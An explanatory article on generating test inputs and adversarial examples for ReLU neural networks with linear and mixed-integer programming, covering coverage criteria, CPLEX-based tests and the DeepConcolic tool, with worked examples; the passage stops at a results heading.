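# Generating test inputs for neural networks with linear programming and exact solvers, and the limits on large models

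## What a test input is and how a solver can produce one

Test generation for neural networks means constructing inputs that make a trained network do something specific, such as mislabel an image or activate a particular unit deep inside the network. People can get such inputs by collecting more data or by changing existing inputs slightly and observing the result. Since about 2017, researchers have also computed them by writing the network as a system of equations and inequalities and giving it to a commercial solver of the kind companies use for transport planning and workforce scheduling. This works because a very common type of network consists of linear pieces. The computation needed can increase quickly, however, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

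### ReLU networks and their linear regions

A feedforward network is a stack of layers. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the total. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the mathematics behind this approach, names the ReLU (rectified linear unit) as the most common activation function. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(u) = max(0, u). A classifier ends in one output per class, with no activation function applied, and its label is the class with the largest output.

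Every step in the network's computation except the ReLU is linear (strictly speaking affine, because of the biases), and the ReLU itself is linear on either side of zero. An input's activation pattern records which ReLUs are on and which are off when the network runs on that input. With the pattern fixed, each ReLU that is on passes its number through unchanged, and each one that is off outputs zero. The network then computes only weighted sums of weighted sums, which combine into one formula, y = Tx + t, with a fixed matrix T and a fixed vector t. The formula holds for every input with the same pattern. Those inputs form a linear region, which is a polyhedron (a shape with flat sides) because the condition that a given ReLU is on or off amounts to a linear inequality.

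A toy network makes this concrete. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs:

- a = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The network's output is y = a − 2b + 0.5, and its label is "yes" when y is at least zero and "no" otherwise. Each ReLU switches between on and off at one diagonal of the unit square. The two diagonals divide the square into four triangles, one for each activation pattern.

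| a | b | Part of the square | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | left triangle | 0.5 |
| on | off | top triangle | x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 |
| off | on | bottom triangle | 0.5 − 2x₁ + 2x₂ |
| on | on | right triangle | 3x₂ − x₁ − 0.5 |

A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a small network of 300 ReLUs. Many of these patterns match no input. Adding a third ReLU to the toy network's single layer would raise the limit to eight patterns, but three straight lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, so at most seven patterns could occur. Huchette and colleagues work through an example with exactly seven. Depth rules out more combinations. For example, if every ReLU in the first layer is off, the second layer receives only zeros and can have only one pattern.

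The number of regions can still grow exponentially with depth. The same survey describes a network with a single input and four ReLUs per layer in which every layer folds the line into four, so L layers produce 4ᴸ regions. Five layers, or 20 ReLUs, give 1,024 regions, far fewer than the 2²⁰ (about a million) conceivable on/off patterns.

### Seeds, oracles and adversarial examples

A test input is only useful with a rule for deciding whether the network's answer to it is a pass or a failure. Software testers call this rule a test oracle. An ordinary program's specification often supplies the oracle, but the right answer for an image classifier is whatever a competent person would say, and nobody can write that down as a formula. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) points out that anyone with direct access to the oracle would have no reason to train a network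 to approximate it.

The straightforward solution is to ask people to label each new input, but the cost is still the bottleneck. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that labelling stop once the estimated rate of finding faults drops below c/v, where c is the cost of a label and v is the value of a fault. In its experiments, this rule exposed 65–84% of the faults for 9–31% of the labelling budget. The rule saves money when the inputs come from a fixed pool, but it helps less with a generator that can produce new inputs indefinitely, since each one needs its own label.

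Another option is to train several networks for the same task and treat disagreement as a sign of error. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that this misses some faults because the networks make the same mistake. Many tasks also lack a second good network to compare against.

Most work on test generation starts from a seed input, an existing input with a known correct label, and assumes that a tiny change to the seed doesn't change the correct label. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) formalizes this with a finite set X of correctly labelled inputs. A new input x′ passes if it lies within a distance b of some x in X and the network gives both the same label. If the labels differ, the pair exposes an adversarial example.

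A common way to measure closeness is the L-infinity distance, the largest change to any single input value. For a greyscale image with pixel values from 0 to 1, an L-infinity distance of 0.1 means that no pixel value changed by more than 0.1, though all of them may have changed.

This oracle takes no extra work to apply, but it assumes that a human would give the same label to any two inputs within distance b of each other. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) makes that human agreement a separate condition in its definition of an adversarial example. If b is too large, the picture may have become a different digit, and if it is too small, the tests barely differ from the seed. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the choice depends on the problem. Even a well-tuned b doesn't let the tests reach faults far from every labelled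 input, which is why the 2021 paper uses a generative model to produce new inputs.

A solver can also generate inputs for a different purpose, such as activating a neuron that no earlier test activated. The condition the solver must satisfy is then separate from the oracle, which checks the network's label afterwards.

### Linear programs, integer programs and their solvers

A linear program (LP) is the problem of minimising or maximising a linear function of real variables subject to linear equalities and inequalities. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way To Optimize* (2025) gives the example of a furniture company that makes *a* armoires, *b* beds and *c* chairs, with profit proportional to 3*a* + 2*b* + *c*. The company can make at most 50 items and at most 20 armoires, and a wood shortage limits it to fewer than 24 chairs. Each constraint corresponds to a flat wall,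 and the walls enclose a polyhedron of permissible plans. If a best plan exists, at least one is at a corner of the polyhedron.

George Dantzig's simplex method uses this by moving from corner to corner along edges that improve the objective. *An Interview with George B. Dantzig* (Albers and Reid, 1986) dates the method to 1947. In the furniture problem, it can start from making nothing, with a profit of 0. Raising the number of armoires to its limit of 20 brings the profit to 60. Adding 30 beds then brings the total to 50 pieces and the profit to 120. Any chair would now displace something more profitable, so no edge increases the profit and the method stops with a proven optimum.

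The simplex method is fast in practice, although mathematicians showed in 1972 that its running time can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. In 2025 Eleon Bach and Sophie Huiberts gave what Quanta's outside experts regard as the first convincing explanation of why those bad cases do not arise in practice. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) and *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts) report that OpenAI disproved a related claim, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, in November 2026. For some polyhedra, the shortest route along the edges between two corners is longer than any polynomial in the number of constraints and variables. No rule for choosing edges can therefore make the simplex method fast on those polyhedra when it starts from a bad corner.

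Solvers can instead use interior-point methods (also called barrier methods), which move through the inside of the polyhedron. Their worst-case running time is polynomial, as Gurobi (2022) noted in a conference talk, so LPs are easy to solve in practice.

A ReLU network is linear within each of its linear regions, so a question about inputs in one region can be written as an LP. A search across regions must also determine whether each ReLU is on or off, which needs variables that can only be 0 or 1. This makes the problem a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers. No known method solves every MILP in polynomial time.

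The standard approach is branch and bound. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics* describes how it goes:

1. Drop the whole-number requirement and solve what is left. This easier problem is the LP relaxation. If its solution happens to be whole where it should be, the work is done.
2. Otherwise pick a variable with a fractional value, say 5.7, and split the problem in two, one part requiring the variable to be at most 5 and the other at least 6. For a 0–1 variable attached to a ReLU, the two parts are "off" and "on".
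3. Repeat on each part, keeping the best whole-number solution so far, known as the incumbent.
4. Discard a part if its relaxation has no solution, or if the relaxation's best value is no better than the incumbent. The relaxation permits everything the original permits and more, so nothing better can be hiding there.

The search ends when no parts remain. In the worst case it visits an exponential number of parts, but the actual number depends on how early the bounds allow it to discard large groups of them.

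CPLEX and Gurobi are commercial programs that do all this. *Integer programming solvers* (Vitercik, 2024) names branch and bound as the main algorithm in both. Both programs add decades of refinements to it. Presolve shrinks the problem before the search begins, heuristics look for a good incumbent early, and separate processor cores work on separate branches.

Gurobi credits most of the recent progress to cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that exclude fractional solutions but no whole-number ones. For example, if three 0–1 variables have weights 7, 4 and 5 and the total weight cannot exceed 15, they cannot all equal 1, so the solver may add the rule that the three variables sum to at most 2. The user supplies only an objective and constraints, and the solver returns values for the variables, reports that no solution exists, or runs out of time.

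### What it means when a search finds nothing

At the seed (0.6, 0.2) in the toy network, a is off, b is on, y is −0.3 and the label is "no". An LP restricted to the seed's own triangle can find the closest point with the label "yes", where distance is the largest change to either input value. It returns (0.525, 0.275), where y is exactly 0 and each input value has changed by 0.075.

Now suppose the tester wants an input with y of at least 1. In the bottom triangle y never exceeds 0.5, so the LP for that region is infeasible. But at (0.8, 0.9), in the top triangle, y is 1.2. An infeasible LP therefore proves only that its own region contains no suitable input. Sun and colleagues write that their LP search will return a suitable pair of inputs as long as one exists, but this guarantee covers only inputs that share the activation pattern written into the LP.

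An exact search over a whole input set removes this restriction. It can be a MILP, or it can branch on the ReLUs directly. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the direct version, which takes a ReLU that could be either on or off within the set (an unstable neuron), splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case, and continues until every case has an answer. A method is complete if, given enough time, it will either find an input with the required property or prove that none exists. In the toy square, where y peaks at 1.5, a complete method would prove that no input gives y of at least 2. Such a proof covers only the set searched, so an image classifier with no adversarial example within 0.05 of a seed may well have one at 0.06. On large networks, the solver usually hits its time limit before it has proved anything.

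Heuristic search can find a test input, but when it fails, it can't prove that none exists. The best-known kind, gradient search, repeatedly computes how the output changes with each input value and takes a step in the promising direction. Sun and colleagues use it on networks too large for their LPs. Gradient search can get stuck even on the toy network. In the left triangle y is 0.5 everywhere, so the gradient is zero, and a search for y of at least 1 that starts at (0.1, 0.5) never moves. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness at scale, where gradient attacks often settle in local optima far from the best solution. When a heuristic does return an input, running the network on it settles whether it has the required property, so an input that passes is as good as one from an exact solver.

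### How test generation relates to verification

Verification checks whether a property holds for every input in a set. Huang and colleagues define it so that a verifier that gives a definite answer must either confirm the property with a mathematical guarantee or return a counterexample. Testing does not provide that guarantee, but it can handle larger networks.

Huchette and colleagues set out an optimisation problem that can either find an adversarial example or prove that none exists near a seed input. For a seed of class i and a rival class k, the solver maximises the rival's output minus the correct class's output over all inputs within a distance ε of the seed. Any input where this difference is positive is an adversarial example, and the solver can stop at the first one it finds without looking for the largest difference. If the maximum is negative, class k never scores higher than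 class i within that distance. If the same holds for every other class, the seed has no adversarial example within ε.

A counterexample from a verifier is therefore a test input that comes with its seed and a failing verdict. However, testers and certifiers want different things from a verifier. Someone trying to certify a network is pleased when the search finds nothing, but a tester has then used computing time without getting a new input. A tester may also want many inputs, or the one closest to the seed, whereas a certifier needs only one counterexample to reject the network.

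Many verifiers are incomplete because they replace the ReLUs with a relaxation and compute only an upper bound on the rival's lead. If the bound is below zero, no adversarial example exists in the set. If it is above zero, Li and colleagues note, the case stays "unknown" unless another search finds a concrete input with a positive lead. The relaxation may suggest an input that the real network handles correctly, which *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls a spurious counterexample. Branch and bound removes these by splitting the problem until it has certified every part or found a real counterexample. Checking a candidate takes less computation, since it requires only one run of the network.

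## Coverage tests from linear programs solved with CPLEX

An LP restricted to a single linear region misses everything outside that region, but a solver can finish it in about a second, so a tester can solve thousands of them. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) used such LPs to look for adversarial examples. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019), the journal version of *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, solved them with CPLEX to find inputs that switch chosen neurons on or off.

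### The forerunner: the nearest adversarial example in one region

Bastani and colleagues wanted to measure robustness. At the time, researchers usually trained a network on adversarial examples from one attack and then tested it with the same attack. But a network can learn to resist one attack without becoming much harder to fool in other ways. A fairer measure is the L-infinity distance from a seed to its nearest adversarial example, whatever method finds it.

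They first wrote the problem down exactly, allowing each ReLU to be either off or on. An LP cannot express an either/or, so they ran the network on the seed, noted whether each ReLU was off or on, and kept only that alternative. Max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest of several neighbouring values, involve a similar choice, and they fixed it in the same way. The resulting LP minimises the distance from the seed, subject to these fixed choices and to the requirement that a particular wrong label gets the highest output.

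Bastani and colleagues call this a convex restriction and describe it as roughly the opposite of a relaxation. A restriction only removes points, so any adversarial example it finds is real, but the method can overestimate the distance to the nearest one because a closer example may lie in another region. It can also overestimate the distance because it tries only the label with the second-highest output on the seed. With ten classes, trying every other label would take nine LPs per seed.

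Even this LP initially took more than two minutes per seed on LeNet, a small convolutional network that classifies the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. Most of the inequalities don't affect the solution, so the researchers added them lazily. Their program first solves the LP with only the equalities, adds any inequalities the solution violates, and solves again, repeating until the solution violates none. That solution is optimal for the full problem because it was already optimal with fewer constraints. This cut the time to about 1.5 seconds. A 23-layer network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, took 10 to 15 seconds per seed on an eight-core processor.

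The LP found an adversarial example within 20 grey levels (out of 255) for 7.15% of the test images on LeNet. L-BFGS, a gradient-based optimiser that took about as long per image, found one for 1.32%. A one-step gradient attack succeeded on one image out of 10,000. Since the LP can only overestimate distances, 7.15% is a lower limit on the true share of images with an adversarial example that close. The CIFAR-10 network was far more fragile, with adversarial examples for 61.5% of inputs at an average distance of under three grey levels.

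The retraining experiment supports the researchers' suspicion about using one attack for both training and testing. After two rounds of training on L-BFGS's adversarial examples, the share that L-BFGS could find fell from 1.32% to 0.99%, but the share that the LP could find fell only from 7.15% to 6.97%. Two rounds on the LP's examples lowered the LP's figure to 5.03%. The LP was used for both training and testing in that case, but L-BFGS's figure also fell, to 1.12%.

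The solver returns fractional pixel values, but image files store whole numbers, and the network often labelled the image correctly again after rounding. For the images used in retraining, Bastani and colleagues therefore required the wrong label's output to exceed every other output by a margin of 3.

### A coverage rule from aircraft software

The LP of Bastani and colleagues constrains the network to give a wrong label, so every solution is a failing test. Sun and colleagues left labels out of their LP and aimed instead to satisfy a coverage criterion, which is a list of internal behaviours that a test suite should trigger. The suite's score is the share of these behaviours it triggers. For ordinary programs, the simplest criterion is that every statement runs at least once.

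Aviation uses a stricter coverage criterion called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Hayhurst and Veerhusen write in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that tests of safety-critical airliner software must achieve it. They also cite an industry survey in which many developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

A decision in this sense is a yes/no expression in the program, and its conditions are the simpler yes/no expressions inside it. MC/DC requires tests that show each condition changing the outcome on its own. Sun and colleagues use the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4", for which four tests are enough:

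| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition, and their outcomes differ. The same is true of tests 3 and 4 for the second condition, and of tests 1 and 4 for the third.

A neural network has hardly any decisions of this kind in its code, because every input goes through the same multiplications. Sun and colleagues therefore treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons of the previous layer as its conditions. Their unit of coverage is a neuron pair, made up of a condition neuron in one layer and a decision neuron in the next. Two inputs together cover the pair if the change from one input to the other has a prescribed effect on both neurons. A neuron can switch between on and off, which the researchers call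 a sign change, or it can keep its state while its value changes. This gives four criteria:

| Criterion | Condition neuron's layer | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Only the condition neuron switches | Switches |
| Value-sign | No neuron switches, but the condition neuron's value changes | Switches |
| Sign-value | Only the condition neuron switches | Keeps its state, but its value changes a lot |
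| Value-value | No neuron switches, but the condition neuron's value changes | Keeps its state, but its value changes a lot |

Sign-sign coverage is the closest to MC/DC. The other three criteria also consider how much a neuron's value changes, because a large change can alter the label without switching any neuron on or off. In the experiments, a change in the decision neuron counted as large if its weighted sum at least doubled for sign-value coverage or grew at least fivefold for value-value coverage. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds are empirical. A change can also meet the threshold without affecting later layers. For example, if the weighted sum of an inactive neuron goes from −1 to −5, it meets the fivefold threshold, but the ReLU outputs zero both times.

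The experiments used no threshold for the condition neuron's value, which made them faster. A value-sign test then only has to switch the decision neuron without switching any neuron in the layer before it, so one pair of inputs can cover a decision neuron and all its conditions.

The main alternative at the time was neuron coverage, which requires only that some test switch each neuron on. Sun and colleagues found it too easy to satisfy. On each of ten digit classifiers, 25 slightly altered MNIST images reached almost 100% neuron coverage, though none was adversarial. A criterion that required a test for every activation pattern would be practically impossible to satisfy.

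### The linear program

The LP starts from a seed s and a pair of neurons, i in layer k and j in layer k+1. Its unknowns are the new input x, the weighted sum u and output v of each neuron involved, and a distance t. The constraints for sign-sign coverage are as follows.

- **Weighted sums.** For each neuron, u(k,i) = b(k,i) + Σ w·v, where b is the bias and the sum runs over the outputs v of the previous layer, each multiplied by its weight w. For the first hidden layer, those outputs are the pixels of x.
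- **States copied from the seed.** If a neuron was on for the seed, then u ≥ 0 and v = u. If it was off, then u < 0 and v = 0. This applies to every neuron up to and including layer k, except the condition neuron.
- **Flipped states.** The condition neuron gets the alternative that did not hold for the seed. The decision neuron's weighted sum must also have the opposite sign from before.
- **Distance.** For every pixel, −t ≤ x − s ≤ t, and the pixel must stay between 0 and 1.

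The objective is to minimise t, which is the usual way to express an L-infinity distance in an LP. The largest of several absolute values is not a linear function, but linear inequalities can require t to be at least as large as each of them. Minimising t then makes it equal to the largest change.

The LP leaves out all layers after the decision neuron, and the other neurons in the decision neuron's layer can switch. This keeps the LP small when the pair is near the input, but the program must then run the whole network on x to check the label.

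The other criteria need small changes to the linear program. Value-sign coverage keeps the condition neuron's state and flips only the decision neuron. Sign-value coverage flips the condition neuron, keeps the decision neuron's state and requires its weighted sum to be at least twice the seed's. This requirement is also linear because the seed's sum is already known.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

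Sun and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a network that has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and no biases. With inputs x₁ and x₂, the weighted sums in the first hidden layer are

- 4x₁ + x₂ for the first neuron
- −2x₂ for the second
- x₂ − x₁ for the third.

The first neuron of the second hidden layer adds up the three ReLU outputs with weights 2, −7 and 1.

The seed is (0.1, 0). Its first-layer sums are 0.4, 0 and −0.1, so the neurons are on, on and off (a sum of exactly zero counts as on, because the ReLU leaves it unchanged). The second-layer neuron receives 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and is on. The task is to cover the pair formed by the first neuron of each layer. Both must switch off, and the other two first-layer neurons must stay as they are:

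- First neuron, now off: 4x₁ + x₂ < 0, with output 0
- Second neuron, still on: −2x₂ ≥ 0, with output −2x₂
- Third neuron, still off: x₂ − x₁ < 0, with output 0
- Decision neuron, now off: −7 × (−2x₂) = 14x₂ < 0

The last condition requires only that x₂ be negative. The first condition is the hard one to meet. If neither input may change by more than t, the lowest value 4x₁ + x₂ can reach is 4(0.1 − t) − t, or 0.4 − 5t, which is negative only when t is greater than 0.08.

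At t = 0.08, the input is (0.02, −0.08) and 4x₁ + x₂ is zero, which still counts as on. Solutions can therefore get arbitrarily close to 0.08, but there is no smallest one. LP solvers also do not accept strict inequalities, so in practice the constraint includes a small margin. Requiring 4x₁ + x₂ ≤ −0.01 gives t = 0.082 and the input (0.018, −0.082). The first-layer sums are then −0.01, 0.164 and −0.1, and the decision neuron receives −7 × 0.164 = −1.148. Both target neurons have switched off, and the other two first-layer neurons have kept their states.

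Sun and colleagues cover the same pair in their text with the input (0, −1), which they chose for its easy numbers. This input is at distance 1 from the seed, about twelve times as far as the LP's input. The LP's input also happens to switch on the third neuron of the second layer, whose sum goes from −0.4 to 0.656, so it covers a second pair as well.

A value-sign test works the same way with fewer flips. From the seed (0, 1), the first-layer states are on, off and on, and the third second-layer neuron, with weights −1, 4 and 9, receives a sum of 8. With the first-layer states unchanged, its sum is −(4x₁ + x₂) + 9(x₂ − x₁), or 8x₂ − 13x₁. The smallest change that makes this negative raises x₁ and lowers x₂ by the same amount t, which gives 8 − 21t. The neuron switches off once t exceeds 8/21, near the input (0.381, 0.619).

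### When the LP misses a pair that exists

The journal version guarantees that the LP returns an input pair whenever one exists. This guarantee holds for a given seed and a neuron pair in the first two hidden layers. Sign-sign coverage fixes the state of every neuron in the condition neuron's layer, so the LP adds no constraints beyond those the coverage requires. If the LP is infeasible, therefore, no second input forms a valid pair with that seed.

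The claim fails when the condition neuron is one layer deeper. Sign-sign coverage then places no requirement on the layers before the condition neuron, but the LP still fixes their states to match the seed's. The same small network provides a counterexample, with (0, 1) again as the seed and the first neuron of the second hidden layer as the condition neuron. For this seed, the second-layer sums are 3, −2 and 8, so the states are on, off and on. The LP has to switch the condition neuron off while the first hidden layer stays on, off and on. But the condition neuron's sum is 2(4x₁ + x₂) + (x₂ − x₁), and both brackets must be at least zero because they are the sums of the two first-layer neurons that stay on. The condition neuron's sum can therefore never be negative, so the LP is infeasible for every choice of decision neuron.

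The input (−0.5, −0.1) nevertheless does what the LP could not. Its first-layer sums are −2.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which is a different first-layer pattern. Its second-layer sums are −1, −0.8 and 4.4, so the states are off, off and on, and only the condition neuron has switched. The two inputs cover the condition neuron together with any output neuron whose sum changes sign between them. (The example places no limits on the inputs, so negative values are allowed.)

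Sun and colleagues discuss this more openly in the 2018 preprint than in the journal version. In the preprint, they write that their encoding is stronger than sign-sign coverage requires and call it a compromise for efficiency, since trying combinations of earlier states would take too much computation. Their program partly compensates by trying other seeds. For each neuron pair, it draws 40 correctly labelled images at random and solves one LP after another until one succeeds. If all 40 fail, the program counts the pair as uncovered, but it has not proved that no two inputs could cover it.

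### Results on ten digit classifiers

Sun and colleagues trained ten fully connected networks on MNIST, each with three to five hidden layers of 20 to 100 neurons and at least 97% accuracy. They ran the experiments on a MacBook with 8 GB of memory. The table gives the range over the ten networks and the number of test pairs generated for the network with the most neurons, which has hidden layers of 76, 55, 74, 98 and 75 neurons.

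| Criterion | Coverage | Adversarial share of test pairs | Test pairs, largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | 86.7–100% | 5.8–18.9% | 20,459 |
| Value-sign | 99.1–100% | 5.0–15.8% | 312 |
| Sign-value | 98.3–100% | 2.4–6.7% | 23,203 |
| Value-value | 93.9–100% | 4.5–21.1% | 293 |

Sign-sign coverage was at least 98.5% for all six networks with three or four hidden layers, but below 90% for three of the four with five hidden layers. Sun and colleagues also found that coverage fell from layer to layer within a network, and they recommend using more seeds to raise it. The copied states are probably part of the cause, because each additional layer before the condition neuron adds constraints that the criterion does not require.

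The adversarial shares need careful interpretation because the researchers set a high distance limit for these figures and then examined the distribution of distances. Their plot for three of the networks runs up to an L-infinity distance of 0.3, almost a third of the range from black to white. At that distance, a person might label the original and generated images differently. The LP minimises the distance only among inputs that have the required neuron states, and any label change is a by-product.

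For comparison, the researchers sampled 100,000 random inputs within 0.1 of a single image for each of the ten networks, and found adversarial examples for only one network. This shows that random noise is a poor way to find them, though the comparison favours the LPs, which started from many images and had no fixed limit of 0.1. A gradient attack would have been a stronger baseline.

The preprint also applies the method to two convolutional digit classifiers, the larger of which has 14,208 hidden neurons. Sun and colleagues compare this with exact solvers, which at the time could handle a few hundred hidden neurons. However, the two kinds of method solve different problems, since each of these LPs searches only one activation pattern. The results also include only pairs between selected feature maps (groups of neurons that share weights). For the larger network, the tests covered 99.7% of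 those pairs, and about 1.6% of the test pairs were adversarial. For the smaller network, which has 1,536 hidden neurons, the figures were 100% and about 7%.

### What the CPLEX calls cost

Sun and colleagues measured the LPs on three of the ten networks, averaging the time per call over 100 runs. Each cell below gives the numbers of variables and constraints and the seconds per call.

| Condition neuron in | 78-62-73-47 network | 87-33-62 network | 76-55-74-98-75 network |
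|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer 1 | 864 / 3,294 / 0.58 | 873 / 3,312 / 0.57 | 862 / 3,290 / 0.49 |
| Hidden layer 2 | 926 / 3,418 / 0.84 | 906 / 3,378 / 0.61 | 917 / 3,400 / 0.71 |
| Hidden layer 3 | 999 / 3,564 / 0.87 | 968 / 3,502 / 0.86 | 991 / 3,548 / 0.75 |
| Hidden layer 4 | 1,046 / 3,658 / 0.91 | – | 1,089 / 3,744 / 0.82 |
| Hidden layer 5 | – | – | 1,164 / 3,894 / 0.94 |

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Each LP has one variable per pixel, one per hidden neuron up to the condition neuron's layer, and two more, presumably for the decision neuron and the distance. It has four constraints per pixel, two per hidden neuron, and two more. Most of the variables and constraints therefore come from the image, and depth adds little to the LP's size on networks this small. From the first to the fifth hidden layer of the deepest network, the number of variables grows by 35% and the solving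 time by about 90%.

A single LP call takes little time, but sign-sign coverage needs at least one for nearly every neuron pair, and the number of pairs between two adjacent layers is the product of their widths. The 76-55-74-98-75 network has 76 × 55 + 55 × 74 + 74 × 98 + 98 × 75 = 22,852 such pairs of hidden neurons. At 0.8 seconds per call and one call per pair, the work would take about five hours.

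Failures can add far more solving time. This network has 23,602 pairs, counting the ten output neurons as decisions, and the program covered 20,459 of them. It tried each of the remaining 3,143 pairs with 40 seeds without success, which makes about 126,000 infeasible LPs. If those took as long as the feasible ones, they would add roughly 28 hours. Solvers often detect infeasibility early, so the real figure may be lower.

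Wider layers have too many neuron pairs to test this way. Two adjacent layers of 4,096 neurons, a common width in image classifiers of the 2010s, have 16.8 million pairs. At one second per pair, testing them all would take about 194 days on one machine, and one second is optimistic because the LP grows too. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, which at four constraints each would add about 600,000 constraints to the LP, compared with 3,136 for an MNIST digit. The calls are independent, so a tester could spread them over many machines, but this would not make each LP smaller.

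To reduce the number of pairs, Sun and colleagues keep only the ten condition neurons with the largest weights in absolute value for each decision neuron. They assume that these influence it most. The number of pairs then grows with the width of a layer instead of its square. On the 76-55-74-98-75 network, this reduced the sign-sign test suite from 20,459 pairs to 2,806. Across the ten networks, coverage and the share of adversarial examples stayed within a few percentage points of the results with all pairs. Two layers of 4,096 neurons would have 40,960 pairs left, which would take about eleven hours at one second each.

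The shortcut never tests neurons with small weights, though such a neuron can still matter if its output is large. It also leaves the size of each LP unchanged. For their experiments on CIFAR-10 and on VGG16, a large classifier of everyday photographs, Sun and colleagues replaced the LP with gradient search.

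## DeepConcolic: alternating between running the network and solving a linear program

The CPLEX tests of neuron pairs started from random seeds, which left many of the LPs infeasible. Running a network is much faster than solving an LP, so a tester can first run every existing test to see which one is already close to the target. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepConcolic, a tool based on this idea.

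### Concolic testing of ordinary programs

"Concolic" combines "concrete" and "symbolic". Concrete execution runs a program on an actual input. Symbolic execution treats the inputs as unknowns and collects the conditions under which the program follows a particular path through its branches. A constraint solver then looks for an input that meets those conditions. Concrete runs are fast, but random inputs may keep following the same few paths. Symbolic execution can target a chosen path, but the solver slows down as the formulas grow.

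Suppose a program reads two whole numbers, x and y. It first checks whether x > 100, then whether y = 3x + 7, and crashes if both hold. Random inputs will almost never pass the second check. A concolic tester might start with (5, 2), which fails the first check. It then uses the solver to find an input with x > 100, such as (101, 2), which passes the first check but fails the second. Next, it keeps the first condition, reverses the outcome of the second, and solves again. The solver returns (101, 310), which crashes the program.

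Real programs have a great many branches to reverse, and Sun and colleagues describe the choice of the next path as the key factor in how well the method performs. In a ReLU network, each ReLU acts as a branch and each activation pattern as a path. DeepConcolic uses a coverage criterion to choose its targets.

### The loop

DeepConcolic starts with a network, one or more seeds and a list of requirements, such as "at least one test switches this neuron on". It then works as follows:

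1. Cross off every requirement that the existing tests already meet.
2. Run the network on the existing tests, and pick the test and the unmet requirement that are closest to a match.
3. Take that test's activation pattern and change the states that the requirement needs changed.
4. Solve for the input that has the new pattern and is closest to the chosen test.
5. Check that the new input is valid, which means that it lies within a set distance of an input with a known correct label.
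6. If it is valid, add it to the tests and return to step 1. Otherwise return to step 2, and give up on the requirement once the computation exceeds a limit.

The loop ends when DeepConcolic has met or given up on every requirement. It waits until then to compare each test's label with that of the nearest labelled input.

Step 2 compares neurons in different layers, whose weighted sums may differ greatly in scale. Suppose the lowest sum is about −10 in one layer and −100 in the next. A neuron at −2 in the second layer is closer to switching on, relative to its layer, than a neuron at −1 in the first. DeepConcolic therefore multiplies each sum by a constant for its layer, which it estimates from a large sample of inputs.

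The toy network from the first section, with a = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and b = max(0, x₁ − x₂), is small enough to follow by hand. At the seed (0.2, 0.6), the weighted sums of a and b are −0.2 and −0.4, so both neurons are off. Neuron a is closer to switching on, so DeepConcolic targets it first. If "on" means a sum of at least 0.02, the LP raises both inputs by 0.11 and returns (0.31, 0.71). The sum of b is −0.4 at both the seed and this new input, so either can be the next starting point. From the seed, the LP raises x₁ by 0.21 and lowers x₂ by the same amount, which gives (0.41, 0.39). The three inputs now cover both neurons.

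### Turning three criteria into constraints

For neuron coverage, the LP requires the target neuron's weighted sum to be at least zero. Every neuron in an earlier layer keeps the state it had for the chosen test, and the remaining neurons can switch. As with the neuron pairs, an infeasible LP does not rule out that another pattern in the earlier layers would have worked. Adding tests to the suite helps a little, because each new test can supply a different starting pattern.

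For sign-sign coverage, DeepConcolic uses the same constraints as the earlier CPLEX tests, which require a condition neuron and a decision neuron to switch sign while the other neurons in the condition neuron's layer keep theirs. DeepConcolic adds a rule for choosing the pair. For a given decision neuron, it picks the condition neuron whose weighted sum is closest to zero.

Neuron boundary coverage requires one test that pushes a neuron above an upper limit and another that pushes it below a lower limit. These limits are usually the highest and lowest values the neuron takes on the training data, according to *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025). DeepConcolic keeps the chosen test's activation pattern and adds one inequality that puts the neuron's sum beyond the nearer limit. This LP can search only inputs that share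 that pattern, which probably contributes to the limited boundary coverage in the experiments.

In all three cases the LP minimises the distance to the chosen test, so linear constraints must be able to express that distance. They can express the L-infinity distance, but not the Euclidean distance, which adds up squared changes. The number of changed pixels isn't linear either, since a pixel counts as one however much it changes. For that distance, DeepConcolic uses a global optimisation algorithm instead of an LP.

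### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

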